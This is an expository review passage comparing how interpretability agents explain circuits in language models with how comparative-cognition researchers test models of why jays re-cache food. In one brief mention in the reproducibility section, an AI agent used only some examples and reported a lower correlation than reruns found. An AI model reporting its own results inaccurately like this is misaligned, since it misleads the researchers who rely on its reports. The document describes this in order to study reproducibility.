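The choice of unit therefore affects whether the cycle converges and what it converges on. Descriptions of single neurons can converge, since researchers can keep testing them on new text. Lists of the neurons behind a behaviour are less likely to converge, because they change with the question, the cutoff and the search method. Lists of heads and blocks are more stable but may explain little about the behaviour. A possible compromise is to describe neurons by their role, such as raising the score of the bridge, so that different neurons in the Lion King and Eiffel Tower chains could count as the same mechanism. Such a description would be more than a new label only if researchers could use it to predict which neurons matter in a new chain before patching them.

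## Language-model agents that run the cycle themselves

Human researchers rarely repeat a whole investigation from scratch, so it is hard to know whether they would reach the same account twice. Agents built on language models can run the experiments themselves, which lets researchers record every hypothesis and repeat the cycle many times. HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent that Khan and colleagues published in June 2026, follows the cycle closely. It starts from a known circuit and explains what each component does.

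### One component through the loop

HYVE takes the components one at a time:

1. **Observe.** The agent writes and runs code that records the component's activations or attention, without intervening, and summarises the results.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes what the component computes.
3. **Test.** It plans an intervention such as ablation or patching, states what result the hypothesis predicts, and runs the experiment.
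4. **Decide.** It accepts or rejects the hypothesis, and its instructions favour rejection if the result is ambiguous. After a rejection, it returns to step 2 with the rejected claim added to its context.

The agent gets three hypotheses per component and five attempts to run code at each stage. If it accepts none of the three, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer. Once it has covered every component, it gives each one a role tag and a short description, then describes the task the whole circuit performs.

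One test network runs the running-fraction program from *Tracr*, in which an MLP marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks. HYVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the MLP's outputs for "x" and for other tokens were about 2.65 apart, while its outputs for the other tokens differed from one another by at most 0.07. It proposed that the MLP detects "x" and tested this by copying the MLP's output for another token into the position of an "x", and then doing the reverse. The effects were 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is a complete switch. HYVE accepted the hypothesis, which matches the role the program gives the MLP.

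The attention head was harder to explain. One agent correctly described it as computing the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to "x" tokens. In the planted program, it attends to all tokens equally. For the input "x a x x", equal attention gives 3/4, whereas giving each "x" double weight would give 6/7. The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the damage varied with the fraction. The damage would vary under either description, so the test could not reveal the mistake.

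### How often the explanations were right

Khan and colleagues built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 planted circuits with 163 components. They labelled each component's role from the program behind the circuit. Two language models judged the written descriptions, and the lower of their two scores counted.

| Underlying model | Role tags correct | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Task descriptions correct | Code that ran without error |
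|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores should be compared with a baseline. There are only five tags, and attention heads and MLPs never share one. Someone could label every head an "aggregator", which summarises information across positions, and every MLP a "mapper", which transforms a single input. They would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%) without running any experiments.

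The task descriptions are also weak evidence of understanding the network. HYVE receives examples of the network's inputs and outputs, with instructions to trust them over the mechanism it has found if the two conflict. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without HYVE's fixed steps. With the same underlying model, Claude Code and HYVE each described the task correctly 76.7% of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading a model's internals have not clearly improved the performance of interpretability agents.

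### Whether testing and revision helped

Claude reached an accepted hypothesis most reliably, while Qwen left many components unresolved after three rounds. To see what the later steps contributed, Khan and colleagues ran a version that skipped testing and kept the first hypothesis. The share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Testing leaves accepted hypotheses unchanged, so any real gain from it presumably comes from revising rejected ones.

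Some of these differences could be chance. When Khan and colleagues ran HYVE three times on 31 tasks, the standard deviation in this score was 1 point for Gemini, 5 for Claude and 4 for GPT-5.4. Only Gemini's improvement is clearly larger than this variation. Skipping the observation step lowered Claude's score by 18 points, more than skipping the tests did.

The first hypotheses usually followed from the observations. In a sample of 17 components, 16 hypotheses from each of the three stronger models did so fully. The models had more trouble with testing. Human raters scored the planned tests from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 1.71, while Claude scored 1.24. But almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, often because of ordinary programming errors. The raters agreed only moderately about which tests were sound. The loop can therefore leave a correct hypothesis unconfirmed because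 of a bug, or accept a wrong one because the test is too weak.

Extra rounds also give wrong hypotheses more chances to pass. If each wrong hypothesis has a 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one of three will pass about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that ordinary estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses along the way. It proposes measures of uncertainty that remain valid however often researchers check the results.

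### Adding three numbers in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that completes sums such as "A+B+C=". They chose ten components and worked out reference roles with their own interventions. Some of the components look important but have little effect when ablated.

| Descriptions of the ten components | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
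| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude saw that one attention head attended mostly to C and proposed that it was the main head carrying C to the end of the prompt. Ablating it did not reduce accuracy, so Claude rejected this hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. To test this, it also ablated two other heads that carry C, and accuracy fell substantially. In the reference experiments, ablating those two heads left accuracy at 41%, and ablating the backup as well reduced it to 12%. Claude would have missed the backup if it had treated the first result as proof that the head did nothing.

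Gemini had written the best task descriptions on the planted circuits, but here it often mistook correlation with the answer for causation. One source of these mistakes is the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for possible next tokens. Applied to the last MLP layer, the lens ranked the right answer among the top five tokens on 57% of prompts, yet ablating that layer lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

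### Published explanations as an answer key

Most circuits in ordinary language models have no planted program to check an agent's answer against, but researchers can instead test whether the agent reproduces what humans found. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with six published circuits, including the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, used the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, proposing several hypotheses in each round.

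They compared it with a one-shot system that gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation straight away. The two systems agreed with the published human explanations about equally often. More rounds therefore did not bring the agent consistently closer to those explanations, even though only the agent could test its ideas on new prompts.

The human accounts used as the standard were not always reliable, and an agent that correctly disagreed with them would lose points. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Another published circuit, which tracks which object is in which box in LLaMA-7B, includes 40 heads that supposedly fetch the right object. When Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples, only 12 attended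 most to that object more than half the time.

Another problem with agreement is that the agent may already know the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-completion circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed the main groups of heads and many of their exact locations. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's reports during the experiments gave little sign of this, since they did not mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology and still contained mistakes. Khan and colleagues had left the name-completion networks out of their benchmark because of this risk.

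An agent could still make informed guesses if a test left out well-known circuits. Claude said it did not know the published circuit for tracking objects in boxes, but it could outline a broadly similar algorithm from one example. Many circuits for retrieving information follow similar steps, so a guess can match the published account without the agent running any experiments.

Haklay and colleagues then tested whether the agent used its experimental results at all. They mixed the real results with a shuffled copy:

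(1 − α) · real results + α · shuffled results.

On name completion, performance dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, the noise made little difference. The agent may have been drawing on memory, but the real pattern may also have still been visible. If a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention, then at α = 0.6 "Mary" still keeps at least 0.32 on every prompt, while the shuffled attention can land on a different word each time.

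*Mechanist* (2026) presents a newer agent system and evaluates its research process as well as its conclusions. Human and AI judges rated how well the system reproduced experiments from 16 recent papers. The system scored 92% for running the experiments and 83% for designing them, the lowest of its four category scores.

### Grouping heads without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (QK) separately from those that determine what it copies (OV). The distance between two heads is

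½ · (change after swapping QK + change after swapping OV),

where each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

The agent had grouped heads with similar roles, and a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. A head's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

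| Average silhouette score | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

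The runs varied a great deal. On acronyms, the agent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.17, so a single run could have produced groups much better or much worse than the published ones. In four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the published groups. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose among runs, but it covers only attention heads and tests only whether they belong together. A group of interchangeable heads gets the same score whether or not the agent describes their function correctly.

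### Training a policy to find circuits

HYVE and Haklay and colleagues' agent both receive a circuit and explain it. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, automated the earlier step of finding one. MechRL does not use a language model as its agent. It trains a small neural network, the policy, by reinforcement learning to remove connections from GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG first narrows roughly 32,000 connections to 3,000 candidates. The policy then removes connections singly or in groups until it chooses to stop. If *f* is the faithfulness of the remaining circuit, *k* its number of connections and τ the target faithfulness, each step's reward is the change in

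*w* · (1 − *k*/3000) − λ · max(0, τ − *f*).

The first part rewards smaller circuits, and the second penalises falling below the target. Suppose *w* = 1, λ = 20 and τ = 0.9. Removing 300 connections adds 0.1, but if that lowers faithfulness from 0.90 to 0.85, the penalty is 1.

A policy trained this way might find circuits that score well without being the parts the network normally uses. Khadka trained it on variants of three behaviours, including name completion, and applied it to seven others without further training. The resulting circuits went through three checks:

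- **Known components.** For the six behaviours with published components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44.
- **Necessity.** Ablating a circuit from the full model reduced faithfulness to about zero.
- **Specificity.** Random circuits of the same size also had a faithfulness of about zero.

These checks make it unlikely that the circuits are pure artefacts of the reward, but each is easy to pass. A circuit that included every component would pass the first two perfectly, and random connections are easy to beat. The circuits were also large, with 480 to 1,175 connections. For name completion, one of the training behaviours, the policy's circuit had 1,123 connections and a faithfulness of 0.96, while ACDC reached 0.90 with only 211. Many of the policy's connections may therefore be unnecessary. ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared.

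A tougher comparison was with a circuit of the same size made from the connections that EAP-IG ranked highest. The policy's circuit was at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours, so the policy had learned to do more than copy the ranking. But it could not recover a connection that EAP-IG had discarded. Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidates.

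### What agreement between automated runs shows

Repeating an experiment can expose mistakes in how an agent carried it out. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reruns interpretability projects, and tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem. In one, an AI agent had used only some of the examples and reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's scores and the full model's. All three reruns gave about 0.72.

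An agent can score consistently across runs without finding the right answer. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten newer agents to find the autoencoder feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 candidates. Over three runs, Claude Opus 5 averaged 65.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the concept, but did much worse when the feature also had to steer the model's output towards it. Their best score on that task was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

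Several runs can agree on a wrong explanation. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied small language models that others had trained to decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, along with estimates of how much each detail of the car had affected them. When the rule was to buy any car from 2010 or earlier, all five runs found it. Another model's rule depended on fuel economy, interior and horsepower, and no run recovered it. Three of the five runs proposed rules based mainly on interior and price, although price was not part of the true rule. These three proposed rules also predicted new decisions best, with 76% to 87% accuracy, compared with 47% and 57% for the other two. Choosing either the most common explanation or the most accurate one would therefore have given the wrong rule.

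Agreement between runs that share a model, tools and tests is good evidence that the result did not depend on a lucky run. It is much weaker evidence that the explanation is correct, because the runs can all share the same remembered answer, unrepresentative examples or inadequate test. Suppose each of five runs has a 60% chance of being right. A majority will be right about 68% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they always make the same errors.

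Changing something the runs have in common, such as the language model, is more informative than repeating them. On the Llama circuit, HYVE used the same tools with all three language models, and Gemini's descriptions differed sharply from Claude's. Five more runs with Gemini might have repeated the same mistakes, but the disagreement between the two models gives a researcher a reason to ablate the disputed components.

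## Why jays move their hidden food: models and experiments in comparative cognition

Comparative cognition is the study of how animals of different species process information. Researchers can't observe mental processes directly, so they too propose, test and revise mechanisms. One of their best-known disputes concerns the western scrub-jay, a member of the crow family that hides (caches) food and digs it up later. Other jays may steal the food if they saw where it went. In 2001, Emery and Clayton let scrub-jays hide worms in ice-cube trays, alone or in view of a jay in the next cage. Hours later, each bird got its trays back in private. It moved a larger share of its worms to new places if another jay had watched it hide them.

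Some researchers concluded that a scrub-jay understands what an onlooker knows and moves its food to keep it safe. This would require a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, which is controversial in any species except humans. Others, including Penn and Povinelli, argued that the birds have simply learned to move food after another bird has watched them hide it. *After 150 years of watching* points out that both accounts rely on the same past experience of hiding food and losing it, so knowing a bird's history would not decide between them.

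The learned-rule account had its own weakness, because almost every new finding seemed to need a new rule. For example, scrub-jays tended to move more of the food they had hidden near the onlooker than of the food they had hidden farther away. To learn this rule, a bird would have to notice that thieves take nearby food more often, but distance probably makes little difference to theft in a small aviary.

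### The virtual bird

A third explanation came from van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*. They wrote a computer simulation, the "virtual bird", with no theory of mind and only one learned rule, a preference for hiding food far from other birds. The rest of its behaviour comes from stress and an imperfect memory:

1. **Hiding.** The virtual bird avoids sites where it remembers hiding food, and sites near an onlooker.
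2. **Moving food while watched.** An onlooker causes stress, which sometimes makes the virtual bird dig up a worm at once and hide it again.
3. **Searching.** Later, when it is alone, it looks where its memory of hiding food is strongest, with some random error.
4. **Moving food in private.** When it finds a worm, it works out what share of its searches in that tray have failed, giving more weight to stronger memories. If the share is above a threshold, it hides the worm somewhere else.

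The virtual bird's memory of an event is stronger if the event happened often or recently. The formula for memory strength comes from ACT-R, a model of human memory in which an event *t* steps ago contributes *t*^(−*d*). With *d* set to 0.2, an event ten steps ago contributes 0.63 and one a hundred steps ago contributes 0.40. Old memories therefore fade slowly, and the bird keeps searching sites it has already emptied.

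Suppose the virtual bird hides five worms and moves each twice because another bird is watching. It now remembers 15 sites, ten of which are empty. If it searches them all and every memory counts equally, two-thirds of its searches will fail, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so it will start moving worms. A bird that hid its five worms alone remembers five sites, all full. The virtual bird therefore moves more food after an onlooker has watched it, even though it has no memory of the onlooker.

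The model has three adjustable parameters: the rate at which memories fade (0.2), the amount of random error (0.3) and the stress threshold (0.6). Van der Vaart and colleagues set them to match the real birds and used the same values for both of the experiments they simulated. The results depended only mildly on the exact values. Five other settings control how strongly the virtual bird avoids onlookers and how readily it moves food in front of them. The researchers called these settings fixed, but they had fitted some of them to the data. For example, they chose one so that watched virtual birds would move each worm about as often during hiding as real ones did (1.29 times on average, compared with 1.2).

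| What real scrub-jays did | Virtual birds | Cause in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved more food after hiding it in front of another bird than after hiding it alone | same, p = 0.03 | More of the remembered sites were empty |
| Moved more from the "watched" tray when they got both trays back together | same, p = 0.02 | More searches failed in that tray |
| Moved more after a dominant bird had watched than after a subordinate one had | same, p = 0.02 | Dominant birds caused more stress |
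| Seemed to move more from the tray nearer the onlooker | same pattern | That tray held fewer worms, so more searches failed |

The simulation weakened one argument for theory of mind, that the alternative needed a separate rule for every result, but it didn't show that real jays lack a theory of mind. Van der Vaart told Audubon, the bird conservation organisation, that no model can establish that a behaviour really has a simple cause. The alternative account was also already becoming more complicated. Scrub-jays seem to remember which bird watched them hide which food, and only those that have stolen food themselves seem to move their own. To explain these findings, van der Vaart and colleagues suggested that seeing an onlooker again might revive the earlier stress, and that only former thieves find a neighbour threatening.

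They also derived four predictions:

1. Birds that move more food in private must already have moved more of it while hiding it.
2. In private, birds start moving food only after several failed searches.
3. Birds move proportionally more food from emptier trays, even if an experimenter made those trays emptier.
4. Any cause of stress makes birds move more food, whether or not it involves other birds.

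### Testing the fourth prediction

When the model came out, the University of Groningen (2012) noted that experimenters were already planning to test it. The first result appeared within a year in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* (Thom and Clayton, 2013), which reported two experiments with eight birds.

In the first experiment, each bird hid peanut halves in the same tray twice, once in view of its cage partner and once in private. Patterns of small dots on the peanuts showed which session they came from. Later that day, alone with the old tray and a new one, the birds retrieved a larger share of the peanuts they had hidden in view (p = .031). This was a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. Thom and Clayton justified it by citing earlier studies with the same result, but a two-tailed test would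 have given a p-value of about .06.

This result is hard to explain by stress because the experiment used a single tray. The virtual bird's stress depends on failed searches across the whole tray, so it should affect all the peanuts there, whichever session they came from. Thom and Clayton inferred this from the model's rules and did not report a simulation of their experiment.

The second experiment tested the fourth prediction by using theft as the source of stress. Each bird hid an average of about 14 peanuts in one tray, and the experimenters secretly removed them all. The bird then got 40 more peanuts, a new tray, and either the robbed tray or another familiar tray that it had only ever had without food to hide. The birds hid about the same number of peanuts in both cases (p = .730). They had apparently noticed the theft, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed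 tray than in the other familiar tray (p = .007).

This is good evidence against the assumption that a single drive, increased by stress, controls both hiding food and moving it. But the prediction was about moving food, and the experiment measured how much new food the birds hid. In the first experiment, Thom and Clayton had also counted how many peanuts the birds hid, not how often they moved each one. They acknowledged that stress might increase moving alone. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The theft result might not rule out a revised model with separate drives for hiding and moving food, but that model would still have to explain why the birds singled out the peanuts that another bird had seen them hide.

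### Keeping a distance

Birds might also hide food far from others for reasons unrelated to theft. *Caching at a distance* (Legg, Ostojić and Clayton, 2016) tested two such reasons in seven Eurasian jays, a related species. The jays might prefer the far location itself, or they might dislike being near other birds.

When a dominant jay was watching, the birds hid a median of four peanuts in a far compartment and none in a near one. They had no clear preference when alone, so they did not simply like the far compartment. The researchers then gave them powdered peanuts, which they could eat but not hide. In view of another jay, they ate a median of only 20% of the powder in the far compartment, so they were not avoiding other jays in general either.

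These results support the virtual bird's one built-in rule, since the preference for distance seems to apply specifically to hiding food. They don't show whether the birds learned the rule from losing food or understand what an onlooker can see.

### Planning or compensating

A related dispute is whether jays plan for the future. In 2007, Raby and colleagues reported that scrub-jays hid more food in a compartment where they had gone without breakfast. The jays might have been planning for a hungry morning there, or they might have a tendency to put food wherever it has been scarce.

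In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) designed a schedule that separates the two explanations. Birds visited three compartments in turn for nine days. In one version, food was available every other day. The table shows the schedule for birds that got food on the first day.

| Compartment | Food on past visits | Expected on next visit | A planner hides | A compensator hides |
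|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes, no, yes | no food (day 10) | more | less |
| Second | no, yes, no | food (day 11) | less | more |
| Third | yes, no, yes | no food (day 12) | more, if it plans that far ahead | less |

On the ninth day, after their last visit, the birds could hide food in all three compartments. Three of the six spread it almost evenly. Quito, for example, hid nine, eight and eight items. The patterns of the other three were at least partly compatible with compensation. The researchers calculated the probability of each explanation given the results: 0.72 for hiding food without regard to compartment, 0.16 for compensation and 0.002 for planning. In another version, which alternated two kinds of food, the best explanation was that each bird had its own favourite food (0.997).

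The experiments gave little support to either hypothesis, but they didn't rule either one out. In the version with one food, the even spread was only 4.5 times as probable as compensation. Each version had only six birds and a single test. In the version with two foods, one bird hid nothing and another hid one item. The changing schedule may also have been too hard to learn in nine 15-minute visits. Amodio and colleagues concluded only that very large effects were unlikely.

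They left a third hypothesis, mnemonic association, for later work. On this account, a bird that finds its food intact remembers hiding it there and becomes more likely to do the same again. This could explain several earlier planning experiments, but not Raby's, in which the birds had only one chance to hide food and so never learned how it turned out.

### Earlier findings that failed to replicate

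Later that year, a second study, *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021), cast doubt on some of the findings these theories were meant to explain. Earlier experiments had suggested that Eurasian jays hide food behind an opaque barrier when another jay is watching, and prefer to hide a food that the onlooker has just eaten its fill of and so is less likely to steal. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues tested whether jays can combine the two kinds of information. They found no sign of this, so they then tested each effect separately.

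| Question | Birds analysed | p |
|---|---|---|
| Do jays combine both cues when choosing where to hide food? | 7 | .21 |
| Do they combine both when choosing which food to hide? | 7 | .83 |
| Do they respond to the onlooker's view? (short version) | 7 | .59 |
| Do they respond to the onlooker's view? (direct replication) | 7 | .56 |
| Do they respond to what the onlooker wants? (with and without a clear barrier) | 7 | .43 and .91 |

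In the direct replication, the birds put a median of 50% of their food out of view when another jay was watching and 44% when alone. Across the five experiments, four of the seven predicted effects were not in the predicted direction.

Several explanations are possible. The experiments were too small to detect modest effects, and the original studies, which were also small, may have overestimated them. The birds were about five years older than those in the original studies. They may also have learned that nobody steals their food during experiments, since they usually found it intact afterwards. Only one of the nine birds in the direct replication had taken part in the original experiment, so the replication mainly tested whether the effect extends to other jays in the same laboratory.

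The study left fewer findings for theories of how jays protect their food to explain, but it did not refute any of those theories. It did not retest the preference for hiding food at a distance, and the original scrub-jay finding is better supported because Thom and Clayton had replicated it. Another group is unlikely to settle the question soon, because Amodio and colleagues knew of no other laboratory that kept Eurasian jays.

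### Association or mental replay

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) built the most ambitious models so far, described in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*. They translated 28 published experiments, with 1,568 measurements, into a form that could be run on simulated birds. Most of the experiments were about memory, planning or the effects of satiety. None of the 28 involved an onlooker, so the models do not address why watched birds move their food.

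Both of their main models include hunger and a memory of what the bird hid, where and how long ago. They differ in how past results affect where the bird hides food next. In the associative model, each combination of food and tray has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and a higher weight makes the bird more likely to hide that food there. When the bird returns to the tray, the weight changes by

- −*a*·*w* if the food has gone or gone bad
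- +*b*·(1 − *w*) if the food is fresh.

If *w* starts at 0.5 and both rates are 0.2, two thefts lower it to 0.32, while two successful visits raise it to 0.68. Seeing the tray reactivates the bird's memory of what it hid there, so the result can affect the preference behind a choice it made a day earlier. A second process raises the weights of trays that are present when the bird is hungry, which produces the compensating behaviour described above.

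The replay model represents mental time travel, the idea that a bird relives past events to imagine future ones. It stores a sequence of trays, hunger levels and results. Before hiding food, it finds the past events that best match recent ones, plays the sequence forward for up to six steps, and avoids the tray if the food there had disappeared.

In one experiment, researchers repeatedly moved a bird's food from tray A to tray B, and the bird came to prefer hiding food in B. The associative model predicts this because the weight for A has fallen, and the replay model predicts it because the replayed visits to A end in failure.

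Brea and colleagues then removed parts of the associative model, as researchers do when they ablate a network. Without the changing weights, the model did worse only on the 11 planning experiments. Removing memory as well worsened its results on the 11 memory experiments, and removing hunger worsened its results on the five experiments about eating one's fill. The experiments can therefore show that a model needs each of these parts. But the two main models have the same memory and hunger parts, so only the planning experiments could distinguish them, and replay gave no overall advantage on those. Brea and colleagues used simulations to design an experiment that should distinguish the two models with a moderate number of birds, but did not run it.

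The results show that mental time travel is not needed to explain these 28 experiments, but they do not show that jays lack it. Brea and colleagues tested only one version of replay. They also fitted each model separately to almost every experiment, because no single set of parameter values could capture the differences between experiments. The models had between 8 and 45 parameters, which made them much more flexible than the virtual bird. In *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, Voudouris, Cheke and Halina discuss both projects and warn against assuming that a mathematical model must be simpler than its rivals.

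The simulations also help explain why replications are hard to interpret. The associative model reproduced the main statistical results only about half the time with the original numbers of birds, but 85% to 90% of the time with ten times as many. An attempt to repeat the breakfast experiments with six Canada jays had failed, and Brea and colleagues suggested that six may have been too few.

### Returning to the memory experiments

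In 1998, Clayton and Dickinson reported that scrub-jays remember what they hid, where and when. The birds hid worms, which they prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which last. After a short delay they searched the worm tray, and after a long delay they searched the peanut tray. Critics suggested that the birds' memory of the worms might have faded. With only two trays, a bird that stops searching one will mostly search the other, whether or not it remembers what is there.

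*Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) analyses an experiment from 2013 and 2014 that used pine nuts instead of peanuts and added two trays in which the birds had never hidden anything. After a long delay, the birds should switch to the nuts if they remember what they hid and when, but spread their searches over all four trays if their memory simply fades.

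Eleven birds started, but only four completed both tests. After four hours, all four searched the worm tray first, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to the unused trays. Including four more birds that had completed only the 76-hour test, the totals were three for the nuts, two for the worms and three for the unused trays. Fading memory explains these first searches at least as well as a switch to the nuts does.

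Total searches shifted towards the nuts after the long delay, but not significantly (p = .272). Worsfold and colleagues also separated precise pokes from broad sweeps of the beak. The pokes showed a significant effect (p = .008), though it came mainly from a preference for worms after the short delay. They concluded that the data add confidence to the original finding. That seems fair for the short delay, but the evidence for a switch to the longer-lasting nuts is weak.

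The wider dispute about this kind of memory also continues. In *Different memory systems in food-hoarding birds*, Smulders and Read (2024) defend their finding that these birds find their hidden food more by familiarity than by recollecting the act of hiding it. They also argue that associative learning is poorly suited to remembering unique acts of hiding food.

### Whether the dispute has converged

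The models and experiments have not converged on one account of why jays move their hidden food. The 2013 experiments narrowed the dispute by making it hard to maintain that stress increases both hiding and moving food. But the choices between theory of mind and learned rules, and between association and replay, are still open.

One reason is that later studies often addressed a different question. The experiments after 2013 tested other behaviours, mostly in another species, and the 2023 models left out onlookers. None of these studies revised the virtual bird and tested it again. Also, only a minority of researchers in the field still use models. In a survey that Voudouris and colleagues describe, 75 of 319 researchers who study animal behaviour used them.

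The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Apart from the failed attempt with Canada jays, every jay study described here from 2013 onwards used birds at Cambridge and had Clayton as a co-author. Because the laboratory was testing its own findings, its failed replications with Eurasian jays are more striking, but its successful ones need confirmation elsewhere.

Testing the virtual bird's first prediction would still be useful. Van der Vaart and colleagues wrote that their whole explanation would fail if watched birds did not already move more food while hiding it, yet most published experiments had not reported whether they did. An experimenter would only need to count how often each bird moves its food during the hiding session, with and without an onlooker.

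## What the study of animal minds does differently

Van der Vaart and colleagues could inspect every memory of their virtual bird, but nobody could look inside a real jay to see whether its memory worked the same way. Researchers have to infer cognition from behaviour, as *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* notes, so they have long worked on what to do when several explanations fit.

| | Animal minds | Neural networks |
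|---|---|---|
| Access to internal parts | Little; most studies rely on behaviour | Researchers can read and replace every activation |
| Exact repetition | Impossible, because animals remember and age | Possible with the same weights and inputs |
| Sample size | Often fewer than ten animals | Any number of inputs, but often one network |
| Model and target | A simulation is separate from the animal | A circuit is part of the network it explains |
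| Outside constraints | Evolution and development | Training data and architecture |
| Common reason for stopping | Researchers end a programme or change their minds | A score seems high enough, or a group changes direction |

A good fit is less impressive when the model is made from parts of its target. The virtual bird's jay-like behaviour had to come from rules its programmers wrote, whereas a circuit consists of the network's own weights and can reproduce more of the network's behaviour by including more of the network.

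Evolution offers some independent guidance about mechanisms. If two related species behave alike and researchers know the mechanism in one, the other probably shares it. But distant species can evolve similar abilities separately. Scrub-jays and cuttlefish, whose lineages split over 550 million years ago, both seem to remember what they ate or stored, where and when. A network's architecture can limit the possible mechanisms more strictly. An eight-layer network, for instance, has too few layers to update an Othello board 60 times in a row.

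In both fields, researchers usually stop while more than one explanation is still possible. Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, wrote that 40 years of research had produced little consensus on whether any non-human animal has a theory of mind. They attributed this partly to prominent researchers ending their programmes or changing their minds.

### Eliminating rival explanations

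Researchers usually support a hypothesis about an animal's mind by ruling out the alternatives. The most common alternative is associative learning, in which an animal links events that occur together, or links an action with its result.

In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, Halina (2022) discusses an experiment in which Seed and colleagues gave eight rooks a clear tube containing food, a trap and a harmless decoy. Seven birds learned to avoid the trap, and all seven then solved a second tube that had a different decoy. But they could have done this by moving the food away from a black disc that marked the trap in both tubes. The team therefore built two more tubes with no useful cue in common, and one bird, Guillem, solved both.

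Guillem had not relied on a single visual cue, but Halina argues that a more powerful kind of associative learning could still explain his success. A rook handles objects throughout its life, so it could learn that solid things don't pass through each other and that unsupported things fall. Ruling out the simplest alternative explanation therefore doesn't establish causal reasoning, just as showing that a circuit outperforms random ones doesn't establish that it is the right circuit.

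Research on theory of mind has a harder problem, because critics can construct a rival explanation for any result. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food hidden out of a dominant chimpanzee's sight. Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, though they probably don't understand false beliefs. But a chimpanzee can judge what another has seen only from observable cues, such as which way it was facing. The rule "avoid food that a dominant animal was facing" predicts the same choice without referring to sight. Critics can revise the rule to fit any new cue that experimenters use.

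As in the dispute over jays, defenders of theory of mind object that their opponents have to keep adding rules. This is a good reason to distrust predictions based on those rules, but an animal could still have learned many separate rules.

A better test gives an animal its own experience of an unfamiliar barrier and checks whether it uses that experience to judge what others can see. The animal has never seen others encounter the barrier, so it can't already have a rule for how they behave around it. Dogs failed a test of this kind, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

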